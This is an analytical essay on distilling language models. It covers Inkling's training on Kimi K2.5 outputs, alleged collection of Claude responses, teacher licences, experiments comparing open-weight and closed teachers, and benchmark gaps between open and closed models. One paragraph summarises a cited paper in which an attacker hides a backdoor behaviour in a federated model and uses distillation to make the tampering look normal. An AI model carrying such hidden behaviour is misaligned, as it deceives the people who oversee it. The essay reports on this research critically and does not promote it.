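In July 2026, Thinking Machines, the American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company had pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling*, post-training started with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". This took a small fraction of the computing power. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, in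 which Inkling made over 30 million attempts at tasks.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in Inkling's "final training phase". This is correct in that post-training comes last, but it could suggest that the data was used at the very end of training. It was used at the start of post-training, before reinforcement learning.

Inkling may have gained a lot from Kimi despite the small share of compute involved, because a short round of SFT can teach a model to write out useful reasoning, and reinforcement learning works much better once a model sometimes succeeds. But Inkling scored 77.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software bugs, compared with 76.8 percent for Kimi K2.5. Imitation alone would not normally take a student past its teacher, so much of that performance must have come from elsewhere. Measuring how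 much the data from Kimi helped would require training a version of Inkling without it.

Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is also relevant to Inkling. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, a month before Anthropic made the accusation. If some of Claude's responses were used to train K2.5, then Inkling learned from Claude indirectly, through K2.5. According to Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Moonshot has denied the later White House allegation about Kimi K3 and credits its own innovations for that model.

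The evidence about Meta is weaker. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported in December 2025 that the company was working on a model code-named Avocado, which it might keep closed. The Los Angeles Times' *INSIDE METAS GAMBLE ON MONETIZABLE AI TECH* says the team was distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* repeats the claim and attributes it to Bloomberg.

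These look like three reports of one story, which comes from unnamed people familiar with Meta's plans. The list of teachers is specific enough to be believable, but the sources were describing a model still in development, and developers often drop datasets before release. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark*, and press reports identify the model as Avocado. The leak therefore isn't enough to determine what any of the three teachers contributed to the released version.

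If the story is true, one of the richest AI companies was using the outputs of its competitors' open-weight models to train a model that it might keep closed.

### Two reviews of Chinese documents

Chinese researchers have described their own distillation in print, and two organisations have reviewed many of these documents. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job adverts and government documents. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, covers dozens of academic and industry papers.

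Many of the examples involve closed American models used as teachers without any public complaint from their providers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

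Five thousand answers is few compared with the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's reports. A provider would struggle to tell such a project from ordinary use, and might not care about it. Publications can therefore reveal small closed-teacher projects that providers miss, as well as open-weight ones that they can't observe.

Jamestown also shared its research with Reuters for an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents linked to the Chinese military. One came from a People's Liberation Army unit whose researchers considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Now that strong open-weight models exist, the same concern about secrecy would give a military developer good reason to run the teacher in-house too.

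Some papers in that collection don't involve an American teacher. As Reuters describes them, a paper from the National University of Defence Technology is about shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and one from the Academy of Military Sciences is about running a target-recognition model on tactical hardware. Engineers have used distillation to compress models this way for years. Counting these papers as cases of Chinese researchers copying GPT or Claude would be a mistake.

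Cheung's most useful finding on open-weight teachers is that most of the research on public-security uses, such as surveillance, appears to distil Chinese models. This is easier to believe because it weakens the article's main argument, which concerns misuse of Western models. But Cheung gives no numbers and only two examples. In the first, engineers at a state-owned electronics group compressed a security model to run inside street cameras. Cheung presents the second as a description of tools for tracing cyberattacks, but the paper cited in the footnote is a survey of how people use language models in that field, so it is poor evidence that anyone built such tools.

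Three other footnotes have a worse problem. Cheung describes papers on hiding commands in images, removing watermarks and distilling Claude, but the footnote for each cites one of the other two. The claim about Claude still has support because Reuters also describes that paper, in which researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

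A paper from the University of Science and Technology of China is, according to its title, about a backdoor attack in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model together. The attacker hides a behaviour in the shared model and uses distillation to make the tampering look normal. Cheung presents the paper as an attempt to avoid detection when distilling, but the attack is unrelated to whether OpenAI or Anthropic can detect someone collecting their models' answers.

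Neither review can be used to estimate the share of projects that use open-weight teachers, because both were designed to find uses of American models. A proper estimate would need a sample of papers or datasets chosen without regard to the teacher, and a record of the teacher used for each. Neither the reviews nor the recipes above include such a count.

Sequoia Capital's essay *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent by February 2026. This statistic counts the model that developers start from, which is usually the student, so it doesn't show which models served as teachers. The Shanghai project would be counted under Qwen even though its teacher was o1.

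### What the licences allow

Developers choose teachers partly by licence. In its documentation for a model released in August 2026, Nvidia says it used "open source permissive models such as GPT-OSS-120B" to write step-by-step solutions in maths, code and science. OpenAI allows Nvidia to build a competing model with GPT-OSS-120B, but its terms for its closed models generally forbid this.

| Open-weight teacher | Licence | Training other models on its outputs |
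|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Expressly allowed, including distillation |
| GLM-5 | MIT | No restriction |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| Inkling | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Modified MIT | No restriction, though very large products must display the Kimi name |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own terms | Allowed, but Google's usage rules also cover a student trained to perform like Gemma |
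| Llama 2 and 3 | Meta's own licence | Forbidden |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Meta's own licence | Allowed with attribution |

Meta's rules are the strictest, though it has relaxed them. Meta says developers could not use the outputs of Llama 2 or Llama 3 to train another AI model, but can use those of Llama 3.1 and later versions if they credit Llama properly. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a developer that distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must also put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name.

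Nobody has grounds to object to distillation from most of these teachers. If a developer trained on ten million responses from Qwen3, the developer would not have broken a contract with Alibaba, even if Alibaba disliked the result.

The old Llama licences show that banning developers from training other models on a model's outputs would not have made much difference. A developer could download Llama 3, generate training data on its own machines in breach of the licence, and tell no one. Meta could only suspect a violation if the student model resembled Llama or an employee disclosed it.

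### What developers leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about their training data than Nvidia or the Allen Institute, so the table of recipes has the least information from the developers with the strongest models. Developers that do publish tend to favour open models, and they have had time to choose teachers they are comfortable naming. A company that had trained on Claude's outputs against Anthropic's terms would have an obvious reason to omit this from its recipe. Published recipes therefore probably overstate the share of open-weight teachers, much as the detected cases overstate the share of closed ones.

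Even a fairly open company can be vague. Thinking Machines named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post for Inkling, but the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), published the same day, says only that some data was "synthetically generated or augmented". *Training Data Documentation*, also from Thinking Machines, confirms that the company generates and uses synthetic data.

The most telling document is Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which the company prepared for the European market, also on the day of the launch. The form asks developers to specify which general-purpose models they used to generate synthetic data, if those models are available on the market. Kimi K2.5 was available to anyone with enough chips to run it, but the company answered that it had used "internal models and third party models", so a regulator who relied on the form would not have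 found out about Kimi.

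## Experiments comparing open-weight and closed teachers

A developer that switches to an open-weight model to generate training data may get a worse student model. The published recipes don't show whether this happens, because each describes only the finished model, not the one a different teacher would have produced.

To compare teachers, researchers have each one answer the same prompts, train a fresh copy of the same student on each set of answers, and compare the copies on standard tests. If the training settings and the number of examples are also the same, the differences in scores should come from the teachers' answers.

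Some of the difference will still be luck, because several of the tests are tiny. AIME, an American maths competition used in nearly all of these experiments, has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Researchers often average many attempts at each problem, but that doesn't increase the number of problems.

Most of these experiments compare open-weight teachers with each other. They are still relevant because the main reason to expect better students from a closed teacher is that the best closed models score higher on tests. If higher-scoring teachers don't reliably produce higher-scoring students, that reason is much weaker.

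### OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts project, whose data the Allen Institute reused in Olmo 3, ran more than 1,000 experiments. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 31,600 examples at a time and averaging its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for most of the project, then compared it with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is about a twentieth of R1's size.

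| Training data | Teacher | All eight tests | Code tests | Maths tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Code | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
| Maths | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Maths | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 |

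Students trained on QwQ's solutions beat those trained on R1's by an average of 1.9 points across all eight tests when the training data was code, and by 2.6 when it was maths, even though R1 itself scores higher than QwQ on average. The student trained on QwQ's maths data led by 6.8 points on the maths tests but was 4 points behind on code. Phi's student could hardly program after training on Phi's code solutions.

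All three teachers are open-weight, but OpenThoughts also used closed models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote questions for the sources that the project generated itself. It also rated the difficulty of the code questions, and the researchers kept the hardest. For maths and science, they kept the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest responses. According to Guha and colleagues, the best filters raised the average score by about 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random, more than the gain from replacing R1 with QwQ. An open-weight model could presumably replace GPT-4.1-mini, since the filter uses only the length of its responses.

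Checking the answers was less useful. The researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried several ways of discarding half. In maths, using a GPT model to verify the answers produced a slightly worse student than discarding half at random (40.0 against 41.6). So a developer that runs its own teacher may not need a closed model to check its answers, at least for SFT on similar problems.

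The project then used QwQ to generate a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 38 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The difference is not due to QwQ alone, because the two students started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and OpenThinker3 had 50 percent more data.

### The opposite result from Klear-Reasoner

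*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reached the opposite conclusion using OpenThoughts' prompts. It compared QwQ-32B with two versions of DeepSeek-R1, the original from January 2025 and an update from May.

| Test | QwQ-32B | R1 (January) | R1 (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
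| LiveCodeBench | 44.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 |

The strongest teacher produced the best student on all three tests, and QwQ produced the worst on two of them. Su and colleagues conclude that teacher quality is a bottleneck in distillation.

Much of this result depends on the May version of R1, which OpenThoughts didn't include in its comparison. Without that version, the two teams disagree less. The students of the January R1 and QwQ nearly tie on the two maths tests, averaging 58.9 and 57.9 respectively. R1's student is clearly ahead only on code, by 6.5 points.

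The mix of prompts could explain the code result. About 70 percent of the published OpenThoughts dataset is maths. If the Kuaishou team's prompts had a similar mix, its student models learned mostly from maths solutions. In OpenThoughts' own test with maths data, R1's student also did better on code.

The students also differed. Kuaishou trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which is newer and stronger than the model OpenThoughts used and may have been better able to learn from R1.

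### Matching the teacher to the student

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best teacher depends on the student. They had eleven open-weight teachers solve 5,000 maths problems, trained five students on each teacher's solutions, and repeated the whole process three times.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
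|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of OpenThoughts' student, QwQ was a better teacher than R1 by 4.7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, R1 was better by one point, and for Qwen3-14B the two were nearly equal. OpenThoughts and Kuaishou could therefore both be right about their own students. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, though, because QwQ was also a much better teacher for Qwen3-4B, and Kuaishou's 8B student is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B in size.

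Qwen3-4B-Thinking was the best of the eleven teachers for two of the students, although it is small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-OSS-120B, which Nvidia used as a teacher for Nemotron, was the second worst for every student.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a useful solution has to surprise the student without being alien to it. They measure this with two numbers for each token the teacher wrote. One is the token's surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that the student gave it. The other is its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. For a whole solution,

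ratio = Σₜ rank(yₜ) / Σₜ surprisal(yₜ)

and a lower ratio is better. A token that the student thought 90 percent likely has a rank of 1 and a surprisal of about 0.1, so its own ratio is roughly 9.5 and the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 1 percent that ranks twelfth has a ratio of 2.6. A token with a probability of 10 percent that ranks second has a ratio of about 0.9, which is the best of the three because the student had already considered it but wouldn't usually have chosen it. Across the five students, the average rank correlation between this ratio and the student's score after training was 0.86 in strength.

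A student model can get worse when its teacher writes in a different style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasons well, on programming solutions from GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on one version of LiveCodeBench fell from 55.1 to 41.3. They then had the two models write each solution together. The teacher supplied the substance, and the student supplied connecting phrases such as "wait" and "okay, let's see". One model wrote up to 20 tokens, a small classifier cut the text where it switched between substance and style, and the other model continued from there. After training on these mixed solutions, the student scored 62.9. The substance of GPT-OSS's solutions improved Qwen's score, but only when the style was close to Qwen's own.

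This method is easy to run with open-weight models but would be hard to run through a closed API that hides the model's reasoning, because the teacher has to continue reasoning that another model started.

A developer can also choose a different teacher for each prompt. In *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to make that choice, based on the quality of each teacher's response and how easily the student could learn from it. Their five students, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 2.7 to 5.6 points more than students of the single strongest teacher. The system sent more than 95 percent of the prompts to smaller teachers.

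Nobody has a reliable rule for picking the teacher in advance. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, recommend the teacher whose opening tokens are easiest for the student to predict. Yang and colleagues tried a similar rule on whole solutions, and it picked the wrong teachers. Magistral-Small's solutions were the most predictable for Qwen2.5-7B, but training on them gave a score of 47.6, compared with 52.0 for slightly less predictable solutions from Qwen3-8B. Developers still have to try several teachers and compare the results, which is simpler with open-weight models because they can download a dozen of them.

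### Direct tests against closed teachers

Direct comparisons of open-weight and closed teachers are rare, and the following two are weak evidence.

Bsharat and Shen (2025), in *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3 Opus and an OpenAI model, which they call "Omni-4" in the main text and "O4-mini-high" in the appendix. They say they collected 90 solutions from each teacher, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set, and got consistently better results with R1's solutions.

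Ninety examples are too few to show much. Elsewhere in the same paper, training on 90 ordinary R1 solutions lowered the student's average from 33.2 to 24.5, so a comparison at this size may only show which teacher's solutions lower the average least.

The appendix gives results for 810 examples from each closed teacher, but the closest R1 results in the paper are for 450 and 900 examples. AIME 2024 was one of the four tests, but the training questions came from AIME 2022 to 2024, so the table below leaves out AIME 2024 and averages the other three tests.

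| Teacher | Examples | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 0 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 810 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| OpenAI model | 810 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 41.4 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 450 | 20.0 | 81.0 | 36.9 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 900 | 26.7 | 84.2 | 41.9 | 50.9 |

R1 was by far the best teacher, even with about half as many examples, and both closed teachers left the student worse than before training. But the teachers' answers weren't equally complete. R1 gave the student its full working, about 12,000 tokens of reasoning for a typical problem. Bsharat and Shen had to prompt the closed models for an explanation, which was closer to a write-up. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, before Anthropic had any reasoning models, and OpenAI hides the reasoning of its o-series models.

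That makes the result a poor guide to what a distiller could gain by obtaining a closed model's hidden reasoning, though a better one to the choice facing a developer who uses only what the API returns.

In the other test, *E2E-GMNER* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find people, places and organisations named in tweets and draw a box around each one in the attached image. Human annotators had already supplied the correct answers, and the teacher added only the reasoning that leads to them.

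| Source of the reasoning | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open-weight) | 63.94 | 54.32 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 63.77 | 53.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open-weight) | 61.23 | 52.74 |
| No reasoning | 62.57 | 53.96 |

The larger Qwen teacher beat GPT-4o by 0.17 points on one dataset and 0.36 on the other. The researchers suggest that Qwen's reasoning suits a Qwen student, which fits the work on matching. But differences this small could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that a student with no teacher scored the same as GPT-4o's student on the second dataset (last row of the table). The best teacher added less than 1.5 points on either dataset, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a large gap between teachers.

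### Coding agents

Closed teachers should have their biggest advantage on long tasks that involve tools, such as fixing a bug in a large program, because a teacher that can't finish the task has no complete solution to pass on.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, the OpenThoughts researchers (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) have since had a teacher model carry out tasks in a computer terminal and trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 of the resulting records at a time. Their default teacher was Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.7. They again report that the model with the best test results isn't necessarily the best teacher.

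The choice of tasks changed the student's score on a set of real software bugs by about 30 points between the best and worst of 95 sources. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* also says that getting the prompts is often the hardest part of building an SFT dataset, especially prompts that come with a working environment for the model to act in.

A closed model helped to choose the tasks here too. The student averaged 17.4 when the researchers kept the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses, compared with 14.1 when they selected tasks at random. The student did not imitate GPT-5's responses.

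Training on the project's final dataset of 100,000 examples raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent tests from 22.8 to 44.8, though the trained model still completed only about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a demanding agent benchmark. A good open-weight teacher can therefore improve an agent a lot, but this result doesn't show how much more the best closed model would have added, which is what developers of strong agents care about.

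Lambert doubts that closed teachers contribute much to the strongest Chinese models. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field where American companies are far ahead, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark. A developer would collect some solutions from a closed model to get started, then do most of the work itself. Lambert adds that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have struggled to get good results from the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but Lambert's own institute builds Olmo.

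### What a developer can do with the weights

An open-weight teacher has some advantages that test scores don't measure. One is that developers can see its full reasoning trace, which closed providers usually hide. Lambert considers data without the original reasoning very hard to train on, and suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

Having the weights also makes on-policy distillation possible. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) is an open recipe for models that handle images and text. The teacher generates no responses of its own and returns only its 32 most likely tokens at each position of the student's response.

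Nvidia's method, as described earlier, compares the two models only on the token that the student actually wrote. The fuller version, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) give in *MOPD*, compares them on every token v in the vocabulary:

L = average over responses of (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Here n is the length of the response, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities given the prompt and the text so far. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities weight the sum, so the loss is highest when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

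For example, a student may be asked to count the numbers up to 999 that are multiples of neither 2 nor 5. It has written "999 − 499 − 199" and now has to add back the multiples of 10. Suppose only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" (the mistake) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 × log(0.60/0.05) = 1.49 |
| "+" (correct) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 × log(0.30/0.90) = −0.33 |
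| "," | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 × log(0.10/0.05) = 0.07 |

The total is 1.23. If training moves the student to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the total falls to about 0.02. The correction comes at the point where the student was about to make a mistake. In SFT, the student trains only on the teacher's solutions, and a good teacher's solutions would rarely include the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to.

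A closed API that returned the probabilities for its own responses still wouldn't be enough, because the teacher has to score text it didn't generate.

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi or Peking University, measured how much this access helps. They trained specialist models in maths, instruction following and software engineering, then distilled them into one student with 30 billion parameters. SFT on the specialists' written responses closed 82 percent of the gap between the student and the specialists, while on-policy distillation closed 94 percent.

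On-policy distillation's advantage over SFT was largest in software engineering. The student started at 35.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the specialist scored 51.2. SFT raised the student's score to 45.8, and on-policy distillation raised it to 50.4. However, SFT did better on one of the two instruction-following tests.

This experiment used the most favourable kind of teacher, because the specialists and the student all came from the same model. Ma and colleagues found that this common origin was critical for stable training. A developer that downloads Kimi to teach an unrelated student may get much less out of the method, and will have extra work to do if the two models split text into different tokens. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the makers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 all distil from several teachers in this way, but with specialists they trained separately for the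 purpose. The South Korean model described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) learned from twelve such specialists, using the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by starting from a small open-weight model and using a larger one from the same family as its teacher, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. It can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its probabilities. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes such a method. No closed provider sells access to its models' activations.

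### Larger students and harder problems

The students in the teacher comparisons are small: the largest, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion. Student size could matter, because in the tests by Yang and colleagues R1 was 4 to 6 points behind the best teacher for the three smallest students but only 0.3 points behind for Qwen3-14B. If larger students can learn more from stronger teachers, closed models would be most valuable to the developers building the most capable systems. But one student of that size isn't enough to establish a trend, and R1 also came within 0.1 points of the best teacher for Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker student.

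Most of the tests also cover school and competition maths or short programming problems. R1 averaged 91 percent on the maths tests in that study, so a stronger closed teacher would have added few correct solutions. The gap between open-weight and closed teachers should be widest on problems that open-weight models can't solve at all, and these experiments contain few of those.

The closed teachers, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, are also old, as both date from 2024. Nobody has published a similar comparison with Claude Fable or GPT-6 as a teacher, and the companies' terms discourage outsiders from running one.

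Alibaba's alleged campaign is a reason to be cautious about the good results for open-weight teachers. Qwen models were among the best teachers in several of these experiments, and Alibaba can run them on its own machines. Yet if Anthropic is right, people working for Alibaba collected Claude's responses on a huge scale. They may have overestimated what Claude could teach their models, but they presumably thought it offered something Qwen didn't.

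## How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones

A teacher model most easily passes on the skills it already has. According to SCSP, the people who allegedly collected Claude's responses for Alibaba wanted its skills in agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks. Open-weight models are well behind the best closed ones in much of this.

The gap between open-weight and closed models limits what self-hosted generation can supply directly. The gap was about three months on general tests in early December 2026. It is at least twice as long on some kinds of task, and there is no gap on a few.

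### The gap in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and 93 days before Raschka's comparison. The lag keeps growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

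By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag has no clear trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. SCSP later put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) also gives a gap of five points on 1 September. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by 23 October, which left K3 11 points behind. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro the same week.

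The scores are uncertain by several points, and a five-point gap is well within that error. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a plausible range of 155.4 to 165.8, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags with its own tests. In April, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it tested what a self-hosting developer would have.

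Mozilla also estimates the lag from data by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. Mozilla finds open-weight models 4.4 months behind. Since the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, this means that at any moment they can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. The open-weight models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. Extending both trends would have them catching up in about eleven months, which is a good reason not to extend them that far.

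| Date | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best available | About 3 months | ECI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | US government tests |
| May 2026 | Best available since January | 4 months | ECI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | US government tests |
| September 2026 | Trend across open-weight models | 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed |
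| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

In the July podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, complain that each side picks its favourite benchmarks, so the same model can look level with the best closed ones or a year behind. Lambert gives no single figure for the gap. The two had predicted that it would stay within a few months during 2026, and Brand admits that they were lucky not to have specified three, six or nine. In Brand's own programming work, Kimi K3 was about as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which would put it roughly three to four months behind.

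### What the average hides

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap depends on the task.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 75.3 | 89.6 |
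| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 is almost as good a teacher as the best closed models for maths solutions at this level, but much worse for examples of whole programs rewritten in another language.

PortBench is also private, so developers can't train towards it. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. *How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Indexes that rely mostly on public tests probably make open-weight models look like better teachers than they are.

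The best-measured large gap is in cybersecurity. In July, the British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven of ten. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never reached the highest level, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it in 20.

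However, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. These would be on for an ordinary API customer, so a distiller could collect much less of this skill than the scores suggest. A gap in ability between two models therefore doesn't always mean an equal gap in the training data a developer can get from them.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on longer tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 does as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks only as well as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and Mantell and Stewart report that it was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version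 of the ECI.

Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, and the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis.

Lambert puts American companies far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark, but gives no scores. An open-weight teacher would therefore produce few worked solutions to problems like these, even if it scores close to the best closed models on a general index.

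Sometimes the open-weight model is ahead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a website. A developer who wanted training data for that skill in late July could have downloaded what was arguably the best teacher available. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index, in the same week that Astra shared first place on Epoch's index.

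All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Brand expects companies to withhold more of their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This makes little difference to an outside distiller, who can't query an unreleased model through an API. But the company that built the model can use it as a teacher on its own servers, so the strongest self-hosted teachers are probably closed models that only their makers can run.

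### How a student can pass its teacher

A student can become better than its teacher at problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem one time in ten. The developer asks for 16 solutions and keeps only the correct ones. If p is the teacher's success rate and k is the number of attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is

1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

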